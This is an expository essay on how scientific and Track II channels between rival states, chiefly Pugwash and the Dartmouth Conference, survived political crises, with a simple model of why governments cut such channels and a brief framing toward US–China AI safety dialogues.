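# How Scientific Channels Between Adversaries Stayed Open During Crises, and What AI Safety Dialogues Share With Them

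## How a political dispute closes a scientific channel

A scientific channel is a repeated arrangement through which scientists or technical officials of rival states exchange people, data, samples or ideas. States that distrusted each other have kept many of these channels open, sometimes through wars and invasions. The World Health Organization has coordinated a worldwide exchange of influenza viruses since 1952, and vaccine makers depend on it because the virus keeps changing. The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to talk about nuclear weapons. In 1959 the American and Soviet academies of sciences agreed to trade visiting researchers. Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty the same year, and it keeps the continent open to research although seven of them claim parts of it. In 1960 prominent Americans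 and Soviets from outside government began meeting at the Dartmouth Conference, an early example of what diplomats now call a Track II dialogue.

Other channels closed within days of a dispute that had nothing to do with their subject. Why some closed and others stayed open matters again because scientists and officials are building channels on AI safety, above all between the United States and China, whose governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Some of the older channels had features that the closed ones lacked, and we need to understand how a closure happens before we can see what those features do.

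### Linkage and retaliation

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. Three days later China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. Several cut military contacts, and another suspended climate talks with the United States, though the negotiators had no part in the visit and the talks did not concern Taiwan's status. In November, after their presidents met in Bali, the two countries agreed to resume the talks.

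The climate talks were already at risk in September 2021, when the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the US climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if desert surrounded it. This was *issue linkage*, which means making cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in another. The suspension eleven months later was *retaliation*, which means cutting or shrinking a channel to punish an unrelated act. Linkage is meant to influence future conduct and can succeed without a cancelled meeting if the other side gives way, while retaliation responds to something already done and may come without warning.

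Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined linkage in much the same terms and used simple two-player games, with two choices per player, to sort it into coerced, threat-induced and mutual forms. Mutual linkage suits cases where both sides would otherwise end up with an outcome they both like less than an available alternative. Stein also noted that some threatened acts are final, as when a kidnapper kills a hostage, while others are reversible, and that this affects whether anyone believes the threat. Cancelling a scientific meeting is reversible, and much of its appeal to an angry government is that the gesture is public and looks easy to undo.

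Linkage can also help open scientific channels. Jepsen's *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* describes two camps among observers of the climate negotiations, where parties negotiate emissions, money and technology transfer together. Optimists expect package deals, while pessimists expect parties to withhold information and hold the talks hostage. Both can prove right about the same scientific channel, since governments may open it as part of a friendly package at a summit and then find that it depends on the goodwill that produced it.

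### Bargaining threats and real connections

Negotiators create some links between issues, while other links already exist. Ernst Haas, a political scientist at the University of California, made this distinction central to the study of cooperation. His *Why Collaborate?* (1980) argued that changes in knowledge and goals lead negotiators to redraw what counts as a single issue, and cited Kenneth Oye's earlier discussion of "tactical" and "substantive" linkage.

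In tactical linkage, a negotiator ties together issues with no inherent connection to win a concession that neither would yield alone. Haas's example was the UN conference on the law of the sea that began in 1973. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, tied the rules for deep-sea mining to the right of passage through straits. States could regulate mining without settling passage, but the coalition had no other way to press stronger states. In substantive linkage, the connection comes from a shared understanding of causes. Experts in developing countries came to treat patents, foreign capital and access to markets as parts of one problem, technology transfer, and to bargain over them together. Haas also described an intermediate "fragmented" form, in which partners share a broad goal but disagree about what causes what. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a review of experiments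 and case studies, still sorts links into substantive and tactical.

The reason a state ends a scientific exchange determines what kind of protection could help. If a state ends an exchange on nuclear reactor safety over a border clash, the link between the dispute and the exchange is tactical, and better design might have saved the exchange. If it ends the exchange because visiting engineers went home with drawings useful for weapons, the dispute is about the exchange itself. A clause that keeps outside disputes off the agenda won't solve that, so the two sides have to change what they exchange. The distinction is less clear for American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. That dispute concerns trade and security but also AI, so the two governments may honestly disagree about whether raising chips in AI safety talks is a tactic.

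*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, gives reasons to expect less linkage by strong states when three conditions hold: many ties connect the societies, including informal ones among people outside government; military questions do not always rank above the rest; and the governments do not use force on each other. Under those conditions, strong states would find it hard to turn power in one field into concessions in another. Rivals in a crisis are far from meeting them. Security becomes their first concern again, and a government can give up a seismology exchange to put pressure on the other side.

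### The gain and the cost of cutting

In a simple model, a government cuts a scientific channel when the gains outweigh the losses. The gains are the signal that cutting sends, the pressure it puts on the other side, and the approval it wins at home. The losses are whatever the channel provided and the trouble of restarting it later.

This example uses invented numbers on an arbitrary scale to show how a government might weigh closing a channel. Countries X and Y exchange earthquake readings, and Y jails a journalist from X. X's government values the signal that cutting the exchange would send at 4, the pressure it would put on Y at 1 (Y can manage without the data) and the approval it would win at home at 3, a total gain of 8. It values the data it would lose at 3 and the trouble of restarting the exchange at 2, a total loss of 5. The gain exceeds the loss by 3, so X cuts the exchange.

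Three separate changes to this example could each keep the exchange at least partly open. If the readings also feed a tsunami warning for X's own coast, and X cannot replace them, the loss might rise from 3 to 8. The total harm to X would then be 10, more than the gain of 8. If instead hardly anyone knows that the scientists meet, the signal and the approval might fall to 1 each, which would reduce the gain to 3, below the original harm of 5. Finally, if X can cancel the yearly public conference and leave the data flowing, it might get a signal of 3 and approval of 2, for a loss of 1 and no trouble restarting. X would come out 4 ahead, compared with 3 from cutting everything.

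The need for approval at home can lead a president to link unrelated issues. Musgrave's *Entangling Alliances* (2010) examines how President Nixon tied limits on Japanese textile exports to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and the State Department both advised against seeking the limits. Textiles from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American industry, and Washington had similar leverage there, yet Nixon refused to link trade and security in those cases. In Musgrave's model, a president proposes a deal that either Congress or a foreign government can veto. One of them may block any change on a single issue, but both may accept a package in which each loses on one issue and gains on the other. The issues need not be otherwise related. Musgrave concludes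 that a president's control of the agenda may matter most because it lets him refuse to link issues. These cases concern allies and trade, so they apply only loosely to rivals and science, but they suggest that a leader who wants to keep a scientific channel out of a political dispute often can.

Politicians who close a scientific channel gain approval at once, while scientists, patients or a later government bear much of the loss. The politicians' decision depends on how much of that loss they feel themselves.

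Using the test on historical cases is circular if one infers the gain and the loss from the outcome, since any channel that closed would then show that the gain was larger. The estimates have to rest on other evidence, such as what officials said before they decided, what the state could have replaced, and what its rivals did with a different channel in the same crisis.

### Eight protective features

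People who design or study these channels credit a few features with keeping them open. Each feature gives a government less to gain from cutting the channel, gives it more to lose, or limits the damage once it has decided to protest.

| Feature | What it is | Main effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Personal capacity | Participants speak for themselves, nobody quotes them by name, and they bind no government. | Lowers the gain: walking out on private persons sends a weak signal. |
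| Shelving clause | A written rule sets the underlying dispute aside without settling it. | Lowers the gain: taking part concedes nothing, so critics at home have less to attack. |
| Narrow remit | The channel handles a bounded technical subject and keeps other quarrels off its agenda. | Lowers the gain: few people outside the field notice a closure. |
| Separate footing | The channel has its own agreement, money and host, apart from the wider diplomatic relationship. | Limits the damage: a freeze in the wider relationship does not stop the channel automatically. |
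| Standing schedule | A secretariat and fixed meeting dates mean that stopping takes a decision and continuing does not. | Raises the cost: an official has to order the stop and answer for it. |
| Counted reciprocity | Each side gives and receives an agreed, countable amount. | Raises the cost: a side that withholds ten visits can expect to lose ten. |
| Shared product | The channel makes something each side needs and cannot easily make alone. | Raises the cost: the side that cuts goes without. |
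| Partial suspension | Some activities can stop in protest while others go on. | Limits the damage: a government gets much of the signal for little of the loss. |

The case for a narrow remit is the best grounded in theory. According to Ruggie and colleagues (2005), in a survey of Haas's work, Haas believed that an international organisation solves problems better when its tasks are specific and separable from national power and status. European cooperation on coal and steel grew into the European Union, while United Nations peacekeeping, which is close to the core of national security, decayed over time. Most of what Haas examined fell between these two, and there cooperation seldom spread beyond its original subject. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that scientists will bring their governments together, but a channel that aims only to survive does not need cooperation to spread.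 In the 1960s, however, the French president Charles de Gaulle abruptly halted the growth of the European institutions' authority, and Haas lost faith in the theory for a time. Technical subject matter gave little protection against a determined leader with a strong enough reason.

Several of the features that protect a channel can also make a government more willing to close it. A shared product protects a channel only if both sides need it about equally. Keohane and Nye argued that uneven dependence is a source of power, so if Y needs the product and X does not, X can put pressure on Y by cutting the channel. When participants act in a personal capacity, a government gains less by cutting the channel, but it may also lose less, since the talks bound nobody. A secretariat that keeps its files and staff through a closure makes restarting easier, which shortens closures but also means a government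 loses less by ordering one.

### Who sits in the room

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track II talks are among outside experts only, and Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials attending in a private capacity. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms Track I and Track II in 1981.

The more official a meeting is, the more it can settle, and the stronger the signal a government sends by staying away. Track I (official) talks can produce commitments, which also makes them the most visible target for retaliation. Track II (unofficial) talks are private and can't commit anyone, but they still depend on governments, because experts need visas to travel and, in some countries, their own government's permission to leave. A government can end a Track II dialogue by withholding either one, without ever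 mentioning the dialogue.

Track 1.5 and Track II meetings usually forbid participants to quote one another by name. The best-known version of this restriction is the Chatham House Rule, which a London institute for international affairs first adopted in 1927. Participants may use what they heard, but they may not reveal who said it or who else was there. This lets a physicist suggest an idea that their government has not approved. It also leaves outsiders without most of the evidence about what the two sides discussed, so it is harder to judge whether a private dialogue did any good.

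### What counts as staying open

Here a channel *stayed open* during a crisis if it met or delivered on schedule, both rivals took part, and it still passed technical substance. The term needs a definition because organisers like to say that their channel never closed, which can mean very little.

A conference that the organisers postpone until tempers cool fails the first condition, even if it later resumes normally. One that goes ahead without the Soviet or the American delegation fails the second. The third condition, that the two sides exchange something of substance, is the hardest to check, because delegations can meet on schedule every time and only read out statements condemning each other. Substance means something usable, such as virus samples, measurements, a draft that the other side's experts marked up, or an answer to a technical question. For channels that met in private, the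 evidence often has to come from memoirs and archives years later, and it comes mostly from people who were proud to have taken part.

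## Pugwash: scientists who spoke only for themselves

Much of the early record of Pugwash comes from Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project. He helped found the conferences, ran them from London until 1973, and wrote their first histories. Historians have since read his private papers, along with Soviet and German files, which confirm some of his account and complicate the rest.

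In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed in the last days of his life, asking scientists to meet and discuss how to avert nuclear war. Russell's group invited scientists to a December 1956 conference in New Delhi, but Russell cancelled it because of the Suez war and the Hungarian uprising. The scientists met instead in July 1957 at Pugwash, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for the meeting. By the official count, 22 scientists attended from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalled thinking it more likely than not that they would break up in disagreement.

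### How the conferences worked

They agreed to carry on instead, and left the organising to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat and Cecil Powell from Britain, Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. The committee chose whom to invite, often on the recommendation of someone already involved, and invited each person as an individual. Nobody could join Pugwash or claim a right to attend, and an invitation one year did not guarantee one the next.

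Conferences lasted three to five days, behind closed doors and under the Chatham House Rule. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued over them in full session, and from 1961 in working groups as well. They talked more freely at banquets, on walks and in small rooms that the committee set aside for unplanned conversations. Afterwards the organisers published a statement of findings and sent it to governments. Kraft and Sachse (2020) show in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that the committee planned this informality with some care, and that it kept its distance from people it found troublesome, eventually including Russell himself.

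Under these rules participants spoke only for themselves, which is Pugwash's best-known protection. The committee gave Pugwash a regular schedule. It met two or three times a year, and from 1959 there was supposed to be a conference every year. Rotblat held the committee's only permanent seat. National groups paid an annual contribution and kept people in touch between meetings. There were ten of these groups by 1962 and 22 by 1967.

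Pugwash also had a loose form of counted reciprocity. From 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each held three committee seats, and in 1962 each dropped to two to make room for Eastern Europe, Western Europe and Asia. The organisers also tried to balance venues between East and West. But nobody counted visits or papers, so a side that sent fewer people faced no automatic penalty.

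Pugwash kept its scope narrow at first, because Rabinowitch and others insisted that scientists should discuss nuclear weapons and leave broader causes to other people. When a humanist association proposed a joint programme, the committee offered only to exchange a few delegates.

Pugwash never had a written constitution, so it had no shelving clause, but its leaders did something similar in practice when they accepted the division of Germany "with reluctance" and invited scientists from both states. It also made nothing that either superpower needed and could not get elsewhere, except perhaps the conversation itself.

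### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Independence took longer to establish because Pugwash began with one rich patron, Eaton, who paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. He also gave speeches and interviews, and on American television in May 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo. Conservative commentators attacked the scientists along with him. The Ford Foundation refused to fund them, partly because it thought they were too political and partly because it assumed Eaton was paying.

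In the spring of 1960 Eaton won the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize, and in June the committee decided to distance itself from him, though its Soviet members resisted. Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, told the others that they were exaggerating the problem, and he and Skobeltsyn opposed a change of name. That September the three American members wrote to the newspapers that scientists had started the conferences and ran them, and that Eaton would attend future meetings only as a guest.

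The money then came from an Austrian foundation, which had already paid for most of the third and fourth conferences, from private donors who preferred to stay anonymous, and in the 1960s from the host country's academy of sciences (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). This freed Pugwash from Eaton's opinions, but it also meant that a state body paid for conferences held in communist countries. The leaders considered registering as a non-governmental organisation but refused until 1991, because they feared that formal status would slow them down and take away their independence.

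### Moscow and Stowe

The sixth Pugwash conference opened in Moscow in late November 1960, fifteen months after the fifth, the longest gap so far. In that interval Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris had collapsed over the incident.

The participants were unusually well connected. The Americans included Walt Rostow and Jerome Wiesner, who were both about to join John F. Kennedy's administration. Two East German physicists attended, as did Gerd Burkhardt, a West German physicist who used his paper to criticise his own government over Germany's eastern border. Outside the sessions, Rostow and Wiesner talked with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, about two American airmen whom the Soviet Union had held since July. Khrushchev freed them days after Kennedy took office. He might well have done so anyway, because he wanted a good start with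 the new president, but Soviet officials learned from the conversation which gesture Washington would notice.

Kraft and Sachse treat this conference as the moment when Western governments began to find Pugwash useful. Pugwash also began to lose China there. Beijing stopped sending scientists after 1960, as its quarrel with Moscow deepened and its own bomb project got under way. The scientists had attended in a personal capacity, but Beijing still decided who could travel.

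The next two conferences took place back to back in Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall on 13 August, and on 1 September the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. The Soviet scientists still came. Rotblat remembered the disarmament meeting as bitter, and wrote that the tests "cast a deep shadow over the gathering". Kraft and Sachse note that national posturing was a constant feature of Pugwash and grew worse in crises.

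The participants still discussed Berlin, and proposed an international science centre in the city and a Pugwash conference there. Burkhardt was enthusiastic about both. *Confronting the German Problem* (Kraft, 2020) traces what happened to the science centre. Werner Kliefoth, another West German physicist, made enquiries in Bonn and wrote to Rotblat in November 1962 that it could not work, because it needed the agreement of both German governments, one of which did not recognise the other. The channel stayed open at Stowe, but the meeting's main practical proposal failed because it depended on governments, which Pugwash was designed to do without.

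### Visas and the German problem

Ten months after Stowe, Pugwash was preparing its largest conference yet, in London, with 175 participants from 36 countries but none from East Germany. Under West Germany's Hallstein Doctrine, which treated recognition of East Germany as an unfriendly act, NATO countries did not accept East German passports. Travellers instead needed a document from an Allied office in Berlin that gave their nationality as "presumed German". The office refused to issue any for the London conference. Günther Rienäcker, the chemist who led Pugwash in East Germany, and the physicist Max Steenbeck, who had written a paper for the conference, were furious.

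A travel rule meant to isolate East Germany, not to close Pugwash, kept out some Pugwash members. The Continuing Committee had hardly discussed the problem until private correspondence prompted it to. Steenbeck met Kliefoth in December 1962 at a party in Göttingen for the physicist Max Born's eightieth birthday, and they discussed the travel rules. Kliefoth then suggested to Rotblat that Pugwash hold its conferences in neutral countries.

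In March 1963 sixteen European scientists met in Geneva and recommended holding future conferences, as far as possible, where everyone could get a visa. The committee agreed. The next three conferences were in Yugoslavia, India and Czechoslovakia, and East Germans could attend them all. Because Pugwash had no fixed home, it could get round a travel ban by moving, which an exchange between two particular capitals cannot do.

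Once German scientists began attending Pugwash conferences, they wanted to discuss Germany. Burkhardt and Steenbeck wrote linked papers on the "German problem" for the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, which was rare for scientists from two states without diplomatic relations. But physicists had no special authority on political questions such as borders and recognition. The statements from Dubrovnik and from the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary sharply criticised the Western alliance, which revived American suspicion of Pugwash.

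In 1965 the Europeans obtained a study group on European security, with members from twelve countries. It met eight times between December 1965 and May 1968, once in the West German city of Kiel. The Continuing Committee closed the group in 1968, worried about the group's independence and the growing influence of its Eastern European members. Kraft's account suggests that closing it ended a collaboration between East and West Germans whose governments would not work together, but that keeping it would have preserved the part of Pugwash that best fit critics' description of the whole organization.

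### Cuba in 1962

Pugwash played little part in the Cuban missile crisis. Its London conference had ended in early September 1962, about six weeks before the crisis began, and no other was due. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis through letters and a private meeting between the president's brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador.

The London meeting produced a proposal that outlasted the Cuban missile crisis, though the yearly conference's survival does not show that it was useful during those thirteen days. Talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes without sending inspectors all over the Soviet Union. In London, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", which a country could host without admitting foreign staff. Despite the crisis, the idea reached Khrushchev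 within four months, and in December he wrote to Kennedy accepting the idea of a few such stations on Soviet soil, together with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, the disagreement was not resolved, and the treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests.

### The Pennsylvania contact

In 1967 Pugwash people carried messages between governments at war. The US government gave the affair the code name Pennsylvania.

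It began in Paris in June, when a small Pugwash group met to discuss Vietnam. The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since 1965. Hanoi said it would not negotiate until the bombing stopped, and Washington wanted something in return for stopping. The group included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and occasional government consultant, and Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist who had served on the Continuing Committee. Ho Chi Minh had stayed with Marcovich's friend Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance, in 1946, and the group thought Ho might agree to see Aubrac.

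Aubrac and Marcovich reached Hanoi in late July. They visited Ho briefly and had longer talks with the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who told them that talks could follow if the bombing ended, and that the United States could end it without any announcement. This was softer than Hanoi's public position. They reported to Kissinger, who passed the message to Washington.

In mid-August Kissinger returned to Paris with a message that President Johnson had approved. The United States would stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would promptly follow, and it would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt during the talks. This was a shift from earlier offers, which had asked Hanoi to cut its military effort first. Aubrac and Marcovich applied to return to Hanoi to deliver the message.

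American bombing then disrupted the diplomacy. Pilots flew more than 200 sorties against the North on 20 August, the most on any day of the war until then, and hit targets in and around Hanoi over the next few days. Military planners had scheduled these raids earlier, but bad weather had delayed them. Hanoi refused the visas, saying the city was too dangerous. Washington suspended attacks near Hanoi from 24 August, but by then the offer looked like a threat. The two Frenchmen gave the message to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, and on 11 September Hanoi rejected it as an ultimatum.

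The exchange continued for another five weeks. Bo kept seeing Marcovich but would not see Kissinger. On 29 September Johnson made the substance of the offer public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 October Bo declined to receive the intermediaries because there was nothing new to say.

Defenders of the contact credit it with the San Antonio offer, which did grow out of the August message, and with the Paris talks that opened in May 1968. The link to the talks is less certain, because by then the Tet Offensive had shaken American support for the war and Johnson had stopped bombing most of the North. It is fairer to say that two private citizens got both governments to state their terms more exactly than they had in public. Marcovich and Aubrac could describe American good faith, but they had no influence on the bombing schedule, by which Hanoi was judging American intentions.

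### Prague, August 1968

On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms. Washington and Moscow had been about to announce a summit to open talks on limiting nuclear missiles. President Johnson called off the summit, and the talks did not begin until November 1969.

The Pugwash conference planned for that September in Nice went ahead three weeks after the invasion, with Soviet scientists present, and the following year's took place in the Soviet resort of Sochi. This is the clearest comparison Pugwash offers between official and unofficial channels, because the same two countries had one of each on the same subject. In the same crisis, the official channel was delayed by more than a year while the unofficial one kept its dates. Johnson could hardly be seen arriving for a summit while Soviet tanks were in Prague, but few voters knew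 or cared that some physicists were meeting in Nice.

Pugwash could not condemn the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as a group and also keep its Soviet delegation, so it was no help to its Czech members. František Šorm, a chemist who had pressed hard for the European study group, lost the presidency of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences after he opposed the invasion. The rule that participants spoke only for themselves gave them some protection from each other's governments but none from their own.

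### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The strongest case that Pugwash influenced policy concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It limited each side to two sites for missiles that shoot down other missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one.

American scientists had worked out in the early 1960s two reasons why defences against missiles could be dangerous, which was not obvious. The first concerns the arms race. If one side can stop 300 incoming warheads, the other's cheapest answer is to build 300 more. The second concerns a crisis. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles, each able to destroy one enemy missile on the ground, and defences that can stop 200. If one side fires everything first, 800 get through and leave the other with 200, which the attacker's defences can stop. If the attacker had no defences,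 those 200 could wreck its cities. Both sides therefore know that, with defences, whoever fires first might escape retaliation.

Many Soviet specialists did not see things this way. Their military planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and defending one's own people looked like plain duty. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University who worked in the Soviet archives, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash helped to change their minds. His case has several links:

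1. In January 1964, at the conference in Udaipur, India, American scientists put the argument against missile defence to Soviet colleagues, and the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical.
2. Americans kept at it in informal meetings that year, some in a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Two Americans who saw the same man before and after reported that he had become more sympathetic.
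3. By 1967 Soviet participants were disagreeing in front of foreigners, a leading scientist for limits and a military official against. That caught the attention of political leaders, and Soviet officials sat in on the study group that December.
4. Senior Soviet scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and to the officials who set the negotiating position.
5. Soviet negotiators then accepted limits, and gave the American scientists' reasons for them.

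The early links are the best supported. The fourth is weak on its most important point, because scientists had access to the leaders but hardly any document shows one urging them to give up missile defence. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) single out as particularly valuable a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. He wrote it four months after the treaty to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to claim some credit.

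The rival explanation is that the argument reached Soviet leaders through official talks. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it heatedly. American negotiators repeated it from 1969. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons. They wanted an agreement with Washington, their existing defences had disappointed them, and the United States had begun to build a system that they might not be able to match. Some Soviet critics of missile defence had never attended a Pugwash conference and reached their views by reading American journals.

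How much Pugwash mattered depends largely on what the Soviet leaders believed in 1969. If their advisers had already told them that missile defence would not work, they had little to lose by giving it up, and Pugwash at most gave them the terms for discussing it. If they were still hopeful, someone had to persuade them that a working defence would be a bad thing to have, and their own scientists were better placed to do that than McNamara. The surviving evidence does not settle this, but it shows fairly well that Soviet advisers heard the argument early, from people they had come to trust, and could answer back. If they had read it in an American journal instead, they would have found an argument about American interests.

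### The charge that Pugwash was a front

Critics in the West said from the start that Pugwash was a tool of Soviet propaganda. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. But Soviet hardliners thought Pugwash served Western imperialism.

Some of the Western charge is true. Governments in the Soviet bloc and China chose their participants for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. *Unarmed Forces* identifies one regular Soviet participant as a KGB agent. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences to spread its own disarmament proposals. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash could always be considered non-governmental when communist countries sent official delegations. Pugwash's leaders also managed how neutral it looked.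 The official figure of 22 participants in 1957 left out Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist who attended, because counting him would have made the meeting look less centrist.

Historians have answered in three ways, and the first is that Moscow did not get what it wanted. When the Soviet government was planning a world disarmament congress in 1960, Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates. Rotblat opposed the request as an obvious propaganda exercise, and the committee declined. Rotblat wrote that Topchiev later took him aside and thanked him for defeating the proposal. Rotblat is the only witness, and the story reflects well on him, but it fits both men's interests, since Pugwash would have been worthless to Topchiev too if nobody in the West believed it.

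Western governments also tried to manage their scientists. Evangelista and colleagues note that some American participants kept in close touch with the White House, and that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one official advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. But Soviet scientists risked more. An American who defied the State Department could lose an advisory post, while a Soviet scientist who displeased the party might never travel again.

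The third answer is that the Soviet scientists' ties to the state were useful. Evangelista called this the "paradox of state strength", because scientists in a centralised dictatorship had less freedom to disagree but an easier route to the people who decided. Western participants could say what they liked, but for years their governments regarded them with suspicion. Rotblat claimed that the Soviet Academy, anxious not to look second-rate, sent its best people, among them the physicists Igor Tamm and Peter Kapitza, who were not afraid to speak their minds. That may flatter them, but truly independent Soviet members would have been far less useful to an American who wanted the Kremlin to hear an argument.

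## Track II dialogues: testing ideas that governments could disown

If a negotiator hints at a compromise too early, the other side may treat it as a concession already made. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), Cousins, who edited the American magazine *Saturday Review*, recalled that President Eisenhower worried about this in 1959 and wanted well-informed American and Soviet citizens to explore possible agreements and report back to the diplomats. If an idea failed, neither government would have proposed it. Pugwash already did something similar for scientists from many countries. Eisenhower's request led to the Dartmouth Conference, where only Americans and Soviets met and discussed almost everything their governments disagreed about.

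### The steps of a dialogue

Track II organisers mostly work through the same steps, and a dialogue can fail at any of them.

1. A convenor, usually a foundation, a university or a well-known private person, chooses the participants. If one side distrusts the convenor, nobody useful will come. If the convenor invites only people who already want agreement, they will agree and then find that nobody at home does.
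2. Each government quietly consents, often just by issuing visas or not objecting. It can also refuse. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones traces official suspicion of private diplomacy back to the Logan Act of 1799, which Congress passed after a Dr Logan went to Paris on his own to discuss relations with France. The act forbids unauthorised citizens to try to influence a foreign government in its disputes with the United States, although no court has ever convicted anyone under it.
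3. The participants meet in private for several days. The sessions achieve little if both delegations recite official positions, and a leak can frighten people away from the next meeting.
4. They write a joint paper or a list of recommendations. People who cannot agree on substance can nearly always agree on something vague.
5. Each side briefs its own officials. Jones observes that many organisers know little about the pressures on officials and present their work in ways that busy people can't use.
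6. Officials take up an idea or say nothing. An official who rejected the paper and one who never opened it are equally silent, so the participants may not learn which it was.

### The Dartmouth Conference

In Moscow in May 1959, Cousins put the proposal to the Soviet Peace Committee, which answered to the Communist Party. The committee had never organised a meeting with Americans who were not pro-Soviet, and it did not approve the proposal until October. Philip Stewart, a long-time American participant, reports in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* (2021) that the committee's interpreter, Alice Bobrysheva, believed only Khrushchev could have arranged the approval.

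The organisers then agreed that everyone would attend as a private citizen, and that the meetings would be off the record and last at least five days, with plenty of free time. The first meeting took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in October 1960, and the Ford Foundation paid for it. Cousins invited the choreographer Agnes de Mille and the lawyer Grenville Clark as well as foreign policy experts, to weaken the Soviet stereotype of the imperialist American. The Soviet party officials behind the other delegation wanted a platform for denouncing American policy, and for twenty years they often got one. By the early 1980s both sides had agreed to limit these speeches, which they called "dumping", to the first hour.

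The third conference opened in Andover, Massachusetts, on 21 October 1962. The next evening President Kennedy announced on television that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. The Americans offered to put the Soviet delegates on the next plane home. They replied that they would stay if the Americans would, and the two delegations talked all week about Cuba and many other subjects.

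Cousins also remembered the meeting as a minor channel for messages. Pope John XXIII asked the group to find out whether the two leaders would welcome a proposal for the Soviet Union to turn back its ships and the United States to lift the blockade. Khrushchev said yes. Kennedy thanked the Pope but replied that the problem was the missiles already in Cuba, and the proposal did not end the crisis. Cousins told this story 24 years later and got some of the days wrong. The meeting kept to its schedule with both sides present, though their exchanges seem to have been more political than technical. The delegates had also arrived before the crisis broke, so closing the conference would have meant sending them home, and it might never have opened if it had been due to start a week later.

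Cousins's later missions to Khrushchev grew out of the Andover contacts. The first, for the Pope, secured the release of a Ukrainian archbishop, Josyf Slipyj. On the second, in the spring of 1963, Cousins went to the Black Sea for Kennedy to discuss the dispute over test-ban inspections. Khrushchev complained that Washington had asked for three inspections a year, then raised the number as soon as he agreed. Cousins insisted this was an honest misunderstanding, and Khrushchev eventually agreed to start afresh. By then Cousins was in effect Kennedy's messenger, so the success is better evidence of the trust the dialogue had built than of Track II's value as a method.

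Participants often call Dartmouth the longest continuous dialogue between the two countries, but it held no full conference between July 1964 and January 1969, the years when the United States escalated the war in Vietnam. The dialogue became much steadier when it set up small task forces. A 1981 conference concluded that détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, had broken down over arms and over wars in other countries, and a task force on each subject followed. The arms control group met 15 times between 1983 and 1992. The regional conflicts group met about every six months from 1982, including the period from late 1983 to early 1985 when the two governments had no talks on nuclear weapons.

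Harold Saunders, a former US assistant secretary of state, led the American side of the regional conflicts group, opposite Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister. Saunders described the group's methods to the sociologist Metta Spencer in *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*. Each side opened a subject with a statement of about ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five minutes. Participants did not read papers, and each meeting began where the previous one had stopped.

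One of Saunders's two examples of what this achieved began in 1981, when the Soviet members insisted that their country's invasion of Afghanistan had nothing to do with the American failure to ratify SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting nuclear missiles. They said President Carter had wanted to drop the treaty and used the invasion as an excuse. The Americans answered that no Senate would ratify a treaty with a government that voters no longer trusted. By 1983 or 1984 several of the Soviets had accepted this. They had thought the linkage was a bargaining tactic, but came to see that the public had made the connection on its own.

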